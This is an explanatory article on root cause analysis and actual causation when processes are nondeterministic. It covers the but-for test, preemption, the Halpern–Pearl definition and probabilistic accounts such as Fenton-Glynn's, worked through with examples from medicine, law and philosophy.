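# Root cause analysis when processes are not deterministic

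## What it means to ask for the cause of an observed outcome

Root cause analysis is the search for the earlier events that brought about an outcome that has already occurred, such as a death in hospital, an engine failure or the crash of a web service. Investigators work backwards from the outcome, using a record of what came before it. They look for actual causes, which are events that helped bring about this particular outcome. Among those they look for a root cause, where the causal path to the outcome begins, though researchers disagree about how to define that beginning. A proximate cause lies close to the outcome on the same path. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two for a practical reason. Repairing the proximate cause often brings only temporary relief, because the problem returns as long as the upstream cause remains.

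Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2024) observe in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* that studies of root cause analysis have kept mainly to deterministic settings, where the same causes always produce the same effects, although change in the real world is often unpredictable. A process is nondeterministic if the same stated causes allow more than one outcome, whether or not those outcomes are assigned probabilities. This makes it harder to say what an event contributed, because the outcome might not have occurred even with all the same causes in place.

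### Uses in medicine, engineering and computing

Hospitals adopted root cause analysis from the study of industrial accidents. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required it since 1997 after "sentinel events" such as surgery at the wrong site, according to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer on a government patient-safety site. One case in the primer concerns a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The analysts found 17 distinct errors, where an inquiry looking for someone to blame might have stopped at the nurse who sent the patient along without a consent form. The errors included a home-made scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number, and a neurosurgery resident who suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists because the procedure had reached a delicate point. Such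 a scheduling system makes a mix-up more likely without causing one every day, and PSNet describes the aim of the method as finding the underlying problems that increase the likelihood of errors. Many people find the name misleading, since several flaws usually have to coincide before a patient is harmed, and some would prefer "systems analysis".

Engineers use "root cause" for very different kinds of causes. In February 2026 NASA released the findings of an independent investigation into the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, which lost manoeuvrability as it approached the International Space Station. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) lists the three root causes the investigators named: NASA oversaw Boeing too loosely, Boeing's propulsion design allowed hardware to operate outside its qualification limits, and NASA's wish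 to keep two companies able to carry crews influenced its view of the risks. When the report came out, engineers were still looking for the technical root cause of the hardware failures. Both earlier uncrewed flights had also had thruster failures. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the inquiries into them had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted an unexplained anomaly.

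In computing, the record is often richer because operators may have measurements of a system's components during normal operation and after a failure. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats root cause analysis as a comparison of these two sets of data to find the components responsible for the anomaly. Picking the component whose readings changed most can identify the wrong one, because a disturbance spreads downstream and may look larger there than at the place where another fault began. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) gives a smaller example, which traces an error on a system's front end back to a user database stuck in an error state.

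### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A doctor who asks what a drug will do for patients is asking about the effects of causes. Whether the drug cured a particular patient who took it and recovered is a question about the causes of effects. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843 and, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), thought the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study than the causes of effects".

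Courts have to keep these questions separate. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a 2014 suit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to prove general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and was prepared to consider it only for the 80 milligram dose. In the two individual cases chosen for closer attention, it held that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation.

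Dawid and Musio use the case of a woman they call Juanita to show what is unusual about attribution. Suppose she took a drug for three years and has diabetes. Both facts are known, and only the relation between them remains to be found. Three other questions about her each involve an event that nobody yet knows about. To forecast whether she will develop diabetes after starting the drug, a statistician needs good records of similar people who took it. If she has diabetes but nobody knows whether she took the drug, the statistician can use Bayes's theorem to estimate the probability that she did, but even a confident answer would not show that the drug caused the diabetes. Advising her on whether to take the drug requires comparing her prospects with and without it, which is a question about the effects of causes.

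General tendencies are a poor guide to the cause of a particular outcome. Lu and colleagues point out that diet may start a causal path to high blood pressure in a population, yet have nothing to do with the blood pressure of a patient who eats well. Diet may also make no difference to the blood pressure of a particular patient who eats badly.

### The vocabulary of causal models

Much of the formal work on these questions uses structural causal models, which owe their standard form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation each, and the equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. Take an invented infection from which people recover only if they take a drug and carry a strain that is susceptible to it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equation for recovery is

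recovery = treatment × susceptibility.

The same infection can illustrate the other terms.

- Context: the values of the background variables that the model takes as given. This patient's strain is susceptible.
- Noise term: an unobserved background variable added to an equation so that its value, once known, fixes the outcome. Nobody has tested the strain, but susceptibility goes into the equation because treatment alone does not determine recovery.
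- Intervention: setting a variable to a value from outside, which replaces its equation. The organiser of a trial hands out the drug by coin toss, whatever the patients' doctors would have chosen.
- Potential outcome: the value that the outcome would take under a given intervention. This patient would recover if treated and would stay ill if not.
- Counterfactual: a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise than it was. She took the drug and recovered, and without it she would have stayed ill.

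Interventions matter because seeing that people took a drug is different from making them take it. If a doctor gives the drug mainly to sicker patients, comparing treated and untreated people will make the drug look harmful even if it does nothing. Statisticians call this confounding. Random assignment removes it because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill anyone is.

Nobody can both treat and not treat the same person on the same occasion, so one of the two potential outcomes always goes unobserved. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes this as a logical limit, not merely a statistical one. The missing outcome has to come from a model. In the invented infection example, the patient took the drug and recovered, so the equation implies that her strain was susceptible. If we keep the strain susceptible and set treatment to 0, the equation gives illness. Keeping the strain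 the same is itself an assumption. Dawid and Musio note that studies of the effects of causes can do without it, but answering a question about the causes of effects in a structural causal model requires the background variable to have the same value in the actual and imagined worlds.

### Four things called nondeterminism

Real illnesses seldom follow an equation that simple. Only some treated patients get better. Writers on causation call a process nondeterministic in at least four different situations.

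People who call a process non-deterministic often mean only that hidden factors affect its outcome. For example, a patient's outcome may be determined by the treatment together with something nobody has measured, such as the strain of the infection, and look random only because that measurement is missing. A noise term represents the hidden factors, and its probability distribution describes how common each of their values is.

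Real chance is a stronger idea, in which a mechanism remains random even when every unobserved cause has a definite value. Watson and Beckers (2026) study such mechanisms in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Two patients could then be alike in all causally relevant respects and take the same drug, yet only one would recover. Records of treatment and recovery, even from a perfect experiment, are not enough to distinguish real chance from hidden factors. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, both kinds of model can produce the same joint probabilities for treatment and the two potential outcomes. Some assumptions do separate them. For example, assuming that no hidden state of a patient guarantees either recovery or illness rules out a deterministic model.

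An outcome can also depend on a choice that someone or something else makes. In the running example of Khan and colleagues, a robot moves between locations, some of them risky. The robot chooses its moves, but the environment determines whether it becomes vulnerable on arriving at a risky location. The robot cannot control the environment's reaction and may not learn of it. The example has no probabilities. By the time anyone looks for causes, the reaction has already happened, but the record of the robot's own actions does not include it. Similarly, a doctor's free decision whether to treat would leave the outcome undetermined for someone modelling the patient.

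Finally, a model may list the possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) allows an equation to return a set of values instead of a single value. In its example, a condition is certain to kill untreated patients, but treated patients may survive. The equation returns only death for an untreated patient, and both death and recovery for a treated one. Such a list is compatible with real chance, hidden factors and somebody's choice, so it is useful when the modeller does not know which of them is responsible.

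### Deterministic equations and a deterministic world

Beckers separates the use of deterministic equations from belief in a deterministic world. Someone may believe that the complete state of the world determines whether a patient recovers, yet doubt that the relevant facts can be expressed as a set of variables that determine recovery through one stable function. That person has good reason to avoid deterministic equations. Conversely, someone who believes in real chance can still use deterministic equations by including chance in the noise term. Dawid and Musio advise interpreting this background variable as covering whatever is peculiar to the occasion, perhaps including random error. If it described only a person's lasting traits, the same treatment would have to produce the same result in that person every time, which they consider unreasonable in most contexts.

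The form of the equations still affects what one can say about a single case. Consider a patient who went untreated and did not recover. In a deterministic model, the noise term had some actual value, and that value determines whether treatment would have saved her. If the equation instead returns a set of possible outcomes, one can say that with treatment she might or might not have recovered. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Beckers quotes, reject the demand for a unique answer because they think it makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the entire future. Beckers wants to keep counterfactuals without requiring a unique answer.

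### A drug, a trial and one recovery

Suppose that in a randomized trial, 70% of patients with some illness recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. We can take these figures as exact, and because assignment was random, confounding does not explain the difference. One patient who received the drug has recovered. Did the drug cause the recovery?

The trial shows that the drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, so a new patient who cares only about recovering should take it. Whether the drug caused a particular treated patient's recovery is harder to determine. Suppose hidden factors fix every patient's outcome with and without the drug. If the drug never harms anyone, everybody who would have recovered without it also recovers with it, and most of the treated patients who recovered would have done so anyway. But the drug might instead cure a larger number of people while keeping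 ill some who would have recovered without it. These cures and harms could offset each other to give the same recovery rates, and most of the treated patients who recovered could then owe their recovery to the drug. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because no patient appears in both groups.

Data from more patients would not settle whether the drug caused a particular recovery. According to *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), even perfectly precise knowledge of a treatment's effects is not enough to tell whether a woman named Ann is healthy because she took her medicine. If hidden factors determine who recovers, the question has a definite answer for each patient, and the recovery rates with and without the drug, 70% and 50%, put the probability of a yes within a range. If recovery is truly random, with those same chances for every patient, there may be no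 fact about how a given patient would have fared without the drug.

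## The but-for test and its repairs in deterministic models

When the same causes always produce the same effects, we can check whether one event caused another by working out whether the second would have occurred without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The patient with the susceptible strain would have stayed ill but for the drug, so the drug caused her recovery. The test fails in some ordinary cases, though, even when chance plays no part.

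### Lewis's chains of dependence

In 1748, David Hume wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as a restatement of his view that causes are regularly followed by their effects. The philosopher David Lewis (1973) argued in *Causation* that it was a different and more promising idea. Accounts based on regularity have trouble distinguishing an event's cause from a side effect of that cause, or from a backup that never came into play.

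Lewis works out what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A had occurred, C would have occurred" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Closeness means overall similarity, which he admits is vague, but he gives great weight to long stretches of history that match ours exactly. The closest world without a given event therefore normally matches ours until just before that event, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents it.

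This rule stops effects from counting as causes of their own causes. Lewis thinks that if a working barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the reading would have been wrong. So the dependence runs only from pressure to reading. An intervention in a structural causal model works similarly, because replacing one variable's equation leaves everything upstream unchanged.

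One event depends causally on another if both occurred, they are distinct, and the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis explained in a later postscript that events are distinct if they have no part in common. A week-long fever would not have occurred without its first day, but that day is not a cause of the fever because it is part of it.

Dependence is enough for causation but not required, because an event c also causes an event e if a chain of events leads from c to e and each one depends on the event before it. Lewis deliberately did not address why people single out one cause as "the" cause, so his account does not separate root causes from proximate ones.

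### Preemption and overdetermination

In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's rock would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Suzy's throw caused the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on it, so dependence is not necessary for causation. Philosophers call this preemption, where one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused.

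Chains of dependence solve some cases of preemption. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) describes two mafia bosses who each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's gunman gets there first and kills him. Without Corleone's order, the other gunman would have killed the chief, so the order fails the but-for test. But if the first gunman had shot and missed, bystanders would have rushed the chief to safety before the second arrived. The death therefore depends on the first gunman's bullet hitting, which depends on Corleone's order.

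Suzy's throw has no such intermediate step. If her rock had vanished just short of the bottle, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl make the same objection in *Causes and Explanations* (2008, first published in 2005) with two fires, one of which burns down a house shortly before the other would have reached it. Doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to propose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fairly radical revision of his theory.

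In overdetermination, both processes run to completion, whereas in preemption one reaches the outcome and cuts the other short. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, describe two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. The death doesn't depend on either shot, directly or through a chain of dependence, so neither shot is a cause on Lewis's 1973 account. Andreas and Günther think both shots should count as causes. Lewis declined to use such cases as tests because he had no firm opinions about them.

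### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it while holding some other variables fixed. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In the modified version, X = x, which may involve one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a model M with context u if it meets three conditions.

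- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is an alternative value x′ for the candidate, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where the arrows stand for interventions and ¬φ means that φ does not occur.
- AC3: No smaller part of the candidate meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would count as a cause too.

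If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test with a single variable is a cause under this definition.

A model of the rock example needs more than the two throws and the bottle. With only those variables, the bottle shatters if either child throws, and nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations are

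SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH).

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In the actual context both children throw.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

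Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test in the second row. It meets AC2 in the third, where BH keeps its actual value and the bottle survives. The third row is an odd situation, since Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock does not hit it. The row isolates the path from Suzy's throw to the bottle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. It does not predict what would have happened without Suzy.

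Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits if he does not throw, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that. His throw is not part of a joint cause either. The bottle would survive if neither of them threw, but AC3 excludes the pair because Suzy's throw alone meets the conditions.

In the example of the two soldiers, by contrast, neither shot meets AC2 by itself, but the pair does, so the two shots together are the cause and each is "part of a cause". If both bullets had been needed to kill the prisoner, each shot would have been a cause by itself. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), he later suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms.

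### Why the definition changed

The 2005 version lets the variables in W take values they did not actually have. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if she threw. The same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl add a condition. The outcome must still occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if only some of the variables in W take their hypothetical values and any of the remaining variables are set back to their actual ones. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle survives when he throws, Suzy does not, and BH keeps its actual value of 0.

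The words "only some" fixed a fault in the 2001 definition. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not fire it, and C kills the prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading of B's gun was a cause of the death. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) attributes the problem to constraints that allowed too many imagined situations.

The 2005 version still gave other unwanted causes. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. The modified definition keeps the poison absent, as it actually was, so the antidote is not a cause by itself. It is still part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, a result Halpern finds not so unreasonable.

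Whether the change helps is less clear in another of Halpern's examples. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the 2005 version, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Halpern does not know which answer is right. The law would typically treat B as a contributor, and he suggests accounting for B's contribution with a separate measure of blame.

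### Dependence on variables and intuitions

The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, and both occur. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are a joint cause, like the soldiers' shots. Halpern then adds a variable for a fire started by the match alone, which has the value 0 because lightning also struck. With that variable held at 0, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is now a cause on its own and the match is no longer part of any cause.

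This model has essentially the same structure as the rock example. Suzy's throw was the cause there because her rock arrived first, but the lightning did not get to the forest first in any comparable sense. Halpern considers the result desirable, because including the variable shows that the modeller cares whether the fire came about through lightning. Halpern and Pearl also defend the dependence on models more generally. They think disagreements about causes should be about the choice of model, since people who argue about causes, in court and elsewhere, are often arguing about which description of the situation is better.

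Fenton-Glynn notes that this may seem odd, because people ordinarily think of causation as an objective feature of the world. One reply is to call an event a cause outright if it is a cause in at least one appropriate model. If the lightning model and a mirror-image model for the match are both appropriate, then both events are causes, which seems reasonable. But this reply requires a standard for appropriate models, which Fenton-Glynn says is not altogether straightforward to state. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed, as one requirement, that an appropriate model entail no false counterfactuals.

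The modeller also decides what can be a cause. For Halpern and Pearl, only variables with their own equations can be causes, so oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire if the model leaves it in the background. Likewise, hospital analysts who treated the home-made scheduling system as background could not have identified it as a cause of the patient mix-up.

The other objection is to using examples as evidence. Halpern and Pearl hold that a definition is best judged by its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples, but intuitions differ and new examples keep appearing. In a variant of the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has already put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, but all three versions of the definition still make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because the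 victim would have died if the poison had stayed in place and the antidote had been removed.

Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and added assumptions about what normally happens. In the coffee story, the situation with poison but no antidote contradicts the assassin's plan, so one can disregard it as abnormal. But the situation that makes Suzy's throw a cause also looks abnormal, because in it Billy's accurate throw does not hit an intact bottle.

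Andreas and Günther object to any test for dependence under imagined or fixed conditions. They argue that such tests give wrong results for switches, as when an engineer diverts a train to a parallel track that leads to the same station. They instead remove information about what happened until the model leaves the outcome open, then check whether adding the candidate cause brings the outcome about. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from what claims about actual causes contribute to communicating and learning a causal model. He does not base his definition on intuitions about examples, which he says are often subjective.

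### Moving chance into the context

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires deterministic equations, but it can still accommodate chance. Halpern and Pearl include in the context whatever conditions are needed to make the outcome certain, such as whether the wood is dry. When nobody knows those conditions, one can assign a probability to each possible context. They mention this as a way to give probabilities to counterfactual statements, and the same step works for causes. In each context an event either is a cause of the outcome or is not. The probability that it was the cause is the total probability of the contexts in which it is:

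Given the evidence, the probability that X = x caused φ is the sum of the probabilities of all contexts u in which X = x is an actual cause of φ.

Suppose Suzy's throws are on target 90% of the time and Billy's 80%, independently of each other, and that Suzy's rock still arrives first. Two background variables, SA and BA, represent whether each throw would be on target. The first two equations become SH = ST × SA and BH = BT × BA × (1 − SH). Both children throw, which leaves four possible contexts.

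| Suzy on target | Billy on target | Probability | Bottle | Cause of shattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.72 | Shatters | Suzy's throw |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | Shatters | Suzy's throw |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Shatters | Billy's throw |
| No | No | 0.02 | Survives | None |

An investigator who knows only that both children threw and the bottle shattered can rule out the last row. The probability that Suzy's throw was the cause is then 0.90/0.98, or about 92%, and the probability for Billy's is about 8%. The probability of necessity of Suzy's throw, which is the probability that the bottle would have survived without it, is 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, because Billy's rock would usually have broken the bottle. Preemption can make the probability that a throw was the cause differ widely from its probability of necessity.

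The calculation assumes that a fixed fact settles what would have happened. Suppose that Suzy throws and misses, Billy doesn't throw, and the bottle survives. Billy's holding back caused the bottle to survive only in the contexts where his throw would have been on target, so the calculation gives an 80% probability that it was a cause. This treats the accuracy of a throw that never took place as a definite but unknown fact.

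This is the kind of unique answer that Dawid and Senn reject for the untreated patient. If Billy's aim depends partly on real chance at the moment of release, there may be no fact that the 80% describes. Moving chance into the context also means that the chance element can never be a cause of the outcome, however much it contributed, because background variables cannot be causes.

Lewis's rule for counterfactuals allows more than one possible outcome. Two worlds in which Billy throws could be equally close to ours, one where his rock hits the bottle and one where it misses. Then neither the claim that the bottle would have shattered if he had thrown nor the claim that it would have survived would be true, so its survival would not depend on his not throwing. Lewis still restricted his 1973 account of causation to determinism because he feared that it could not cover every kind of causation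 under chance. He later turned to how causes change an outcome's probability.

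## Causes as events that raise the chance of the outcome

In a 1986 postscript to his paper on causation, Lewis extended his account to processes involving chance. He proposed that an outcome depends on an earlier event if both occurred and the outcome's chance would have been much lower without that event. Fenton-Glynn gives the example of an unstable atom that decays after someone bombards it with neutrons. The atom might have decayed anyway, so the bombardment fails the but-for test, but it passes Lewis's test if it made the decay much more likely.

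A cause need not make the outcome likely. If an exposure raises a worker's risk of a disease from one in a million to one in a thousand, and she gets the disease, the exposure is a cause on this account. Lewis also kept his chains of dependence, but each link now has to raise the chance of the next. The but-for test becomes the extreme case, where the outcome would have had no chance without the cause.

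It is sometimes unclear whether a chance is "much lower." In the drug trial described earlier, 70% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones recover. If recovery is truly random and every patient has these same chances, the drug raised a treated patient's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is unclear whether 0.5 counts as much lower. Fenton-Glynn's own definition, below, requires only that the chance would have been lower.

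### Chances and frequencies

Other philosophers compared conditional probabilities, which say how probable an outcome is among cases where the candidate cause is present or absent. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C is a cause of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

If a cause is an event that raises the probability of its effect, smoking is a cause of lung cancer because smokers get it more often than non-smokers, even though many smokers never do. But whenever one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first, so this definition doesn't distinguish a cause from its effect. It also makes a falling barometer a cause of the storm that follows. Hans Reichenbach, whose posthumous 1956 book contains the first fully developed theory of this kind, required causes to come before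 their effects. He also excluded any candidate that stops making a difference once we take some earlier or simultaneous event into account. This excludes the barometer, because among days with the same air pressure, its reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm.

Lewis's test excludes the barometer more directly. If someone had moved the needle by hand, the chance of a storm would have stayed the same. Fenton-Glynn writes this kind of comparison with Pearl's "do" notation, which marks an intervention:

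P(φ | do(X = x)) > P(φ | do(X = x′)).

Here φ is the outcome, x is the candidate's actual value and x′ is an alternative. The comparison still makes sense when the candidate was certain to occur, even though conditioning on its absence would then require dividing by zero.

Frequencies also depend on the group chosen. Papineau (1985) imagines that 90% of people with a streptococcal infection recover after taking penicillin, but only 10% of those over 70 do. An old person takes penicillin and recovers. Both percentages describe groups that include this patient, but neither shows how the patient would have fared without the drug. Lewis's test compares the chance of the outcome in this one case with and without the cause. Investigators can't observe those chances directly, so they still have to estimate them from people they consider similar.

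### Causes that lower the chance

Hitchcock credits the best-known counterexample to chance-raising to Deborah Rosen, and Patrick Suppes presented it in a 1970 book. A golfer slices her drive well to the right of the hole, but the ball hits a tree branch and bounces in. The slice seems to be a cause of the hole-in-one, even though it made a hole-in-one less likely.

Some invented figures show how Lewis's chains handle this case. Suppose a straight drive has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going in. A sliced ball has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the branch at a helpful angle, then a 1 in 10 chance of going in, and it can't go in any other way. The slice therefore cut the chance of a hole-in-one from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. But the bounce depended on the slice, and the hole-in-one depended on the bounce, so on Lewis's account the slice is a cause by way of the bounce. Northcott instead proposes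 that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect at some later time. He thinks this condition may describe human psychology better than the world, because people judge causes as if they were committed determinists.

Philosophers disagree about whether an event that made an outcome less likely can be one of its causes. Futility Closet's *Hazards* (2022) quotes Helen Beebee's version of a golf example, in which a squirrel kicks a well-aimed ball away from the hole and a branch then deflects it in. Some philosophers call the kick a cause of the hole-in-one, some say the ball went in despite the kick, and others accept both descriptions. If a gardener sprays a plant with weedkiller and the plant survives, the spray also made the outcome less likely, but hardly anyone would say that it caused the plant to survive. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation*, by Elliott Sober, uses a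 kicked golf ball and a sprayed plant as examples of cases that can have identical probabilities but differ in what caused what. Telling them apart requires looking at what happened between the candidate cause and the outcome.

Preemption gives a less disputed example of a cause that lowers the chance of the outcome. Fenton-Glynn returns to the two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, who each order a gunman to kill a police chief, but this time the gunmen are unreliable.

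- Corleone's gunman, Sonny, arrives first. If ordered, he shoots with a chance of 0.9, and a shot kills the chief with a chance of 0.5.
- Barzini's gunman, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny does not shoot, because even a missed shot would make bystanders rush the chief to safety. Given the opportunity, Turk shoots with a chance of 0.9, and a shot kills with a chance of 0.9.

Both bosses give the order, and Sonny shoots the chief dead. With Corleone's order, the chance of the chief's death was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.531. Without it, Turk would have had the opportunity to shoot, and the chance would have been 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Corleone's order caused the death but also made it less likely, because it sent Sonny, a worse shot, ahead of Turk.

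A chain of events can explain this case too. Corleone's order raised the chance that Sonny's bullet would hit from almost nothing to 0.45, and if the bullet had missed, the chief would have escaped. The case of the two children throwing rocks is harder. With Suzy on target 90% of the time and Billy 80%, Suzy's throw raised the chance of the bottle shattering from 0.80 to 0.98. It is doubtful that 0.80 counts as much lower than 0.98, and no event along her rock's path makes a bigger difference, because Billy's rock is close behind throughout.

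### Chance-raisers that are not causes

Barzini's order raised the chance of the chief's death from 0.45, when only Sonny could have killed him, to 0.531, when both bosses gave the order. But it did not cause the death, since Turk never fired.

Lewis could reply that 0.45 is not much lower than 0.531, but that reply depends on the figures. If Sonny's shots killed only one time in twenty, Barzini's order would nearly triple the chance, from 0.045 to 0.126, and Turk would still have played no part in the death. Chains do not help because they can only add causes to the list.

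A process can also fail to finish purely by chance, which Fenton-Glynn calls "fizzling", a term borrowed from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. Suppose both bosses give the order, but by chance neither Sonny nor Turk shoots, and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Neither order caused his death, but Barzini's had raised the chance of it, and Corleone's would have too if Turk had not been available as a backup.

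### Fenton-Glynn's definition

One repair is to compare the chances while holding other events fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do in the deterministic case. If we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot, Corleone's order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45. But this alone doesn't exclude Barzini's order as a cause, because if we instead suppose that Sonny did not shoot, Barzini's order raises the chance from about 0 to 0.81.

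Fenton-Glynn therefore adds a check on whether the process from the candidate to the outcome was complete. His definition extends the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and uses a probabilistic causal model, in which an intervention gives a probability for each combination of values instead of fixing one combination. The variables outside the context fall into two sets, Z, which contains the candidate X, the outcome and usually the events between them, and W, which contains the rest. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions for at least one such division.

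- PC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- PC2(a): For some alternative x′ and some setting w′ of the variables in W, the candidate raises the probability of the outcome. In symbols, P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′)).
- PC2(b): The probability with the candidate stays above the probability without it when any selection Z′ of the variables in Z also takes its actual values z\*. In symbols, P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z\*)) must also exceed P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′)).
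- PC3: The candidate has no part that makes no difference to these probabilities.

The table applies PC2 to the original story, in which Sonny shoots and kills the chief. PC2(b) adds actual events only to the situation with the order.

| Order | Setting of other events | Actual event added | Chance of death with the order | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone's | None | None | 0.531 | 0.81 |
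| Corleone's | Turk does not shoot | None | 0.45 | About 0 |
| Corleone's | Turk does not shoot | Sonny shoots | 0.5 | About 0 |
| Barzini's | None | None | 0.531 | 0.45 |
| Barzini's | Sonny does not shoot | None | 0.81 | About 0 |
| Barzini's | Sonny does not shoot | Turk does not shoot | About 0 | About 0 |

Corleone's order meets PC2(a) in the second row and PC2(b) in the third. Barzini's order fails PC2(b) in the last row, because it could have killed the chief only through Turk, who did not shoot. Barzini's order does not meet both conditions under any other setting. The definition also gives the expected result for the rocks, provided the model has variables for whose rock hits.

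When both plans fail and the chief dies of a heart attack, PC2(b) also excludes Corleone's order as a cause, because the order no longer makes the death more likely once we add that Sonny did not shoot.

Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb propose a different extension in *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*. They use "soft" interventions, which give a variable a probability distribution instead of a single value. In the heart attack case, a soft intervention leaves Sonny's chance of shooting at 0.9, although he did not shoot, so Corleone's order still qualifies as relevant to the death. They are defining causal relevance, which is broader than actual causation and also covers factors that make the outcome less likely. Fenton-Glynn argues that the example still counts against their account, because the process from the order to the death was incomplete.

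### Cases that depend on the model or the comparison

Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the right answer for a fizzled process only if the model includes the stage at which the process stopped. Suppose Sonny shoots and misses, and the chief then dies of a heart attack. Fenton-Glynn's model has variables for the orders, for whether each gunman shoots and for the death, but not for whether a bullet hits. If Turk is kept from shooting, the chance of death is 0.5 when Corleone gives his order and Sonny shoots, and about 0 when Corleone gives no order. The order would therefore count as a cause of the heart-attack death. Adding a variable for whether the bullet hits corrects this, just as variables for whose rock hits were needed in the deterministic case.

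Sometimes there is no further stage to add. If a model of the trial includes only treatment and recovery, the drug counts as a cause of recovery in every treated patient who recovers, because it raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7. One could object that many of them would have recovered anyway. In his postscript, Lewis rejected the assumption behind this sort of objection, that in each case the outcome either definitely would or definitely would not have occurred without the cause. His answer is plausible if recovery is truly random, but if hidden factors determine who recovers, the probability of necessity is a better guide.

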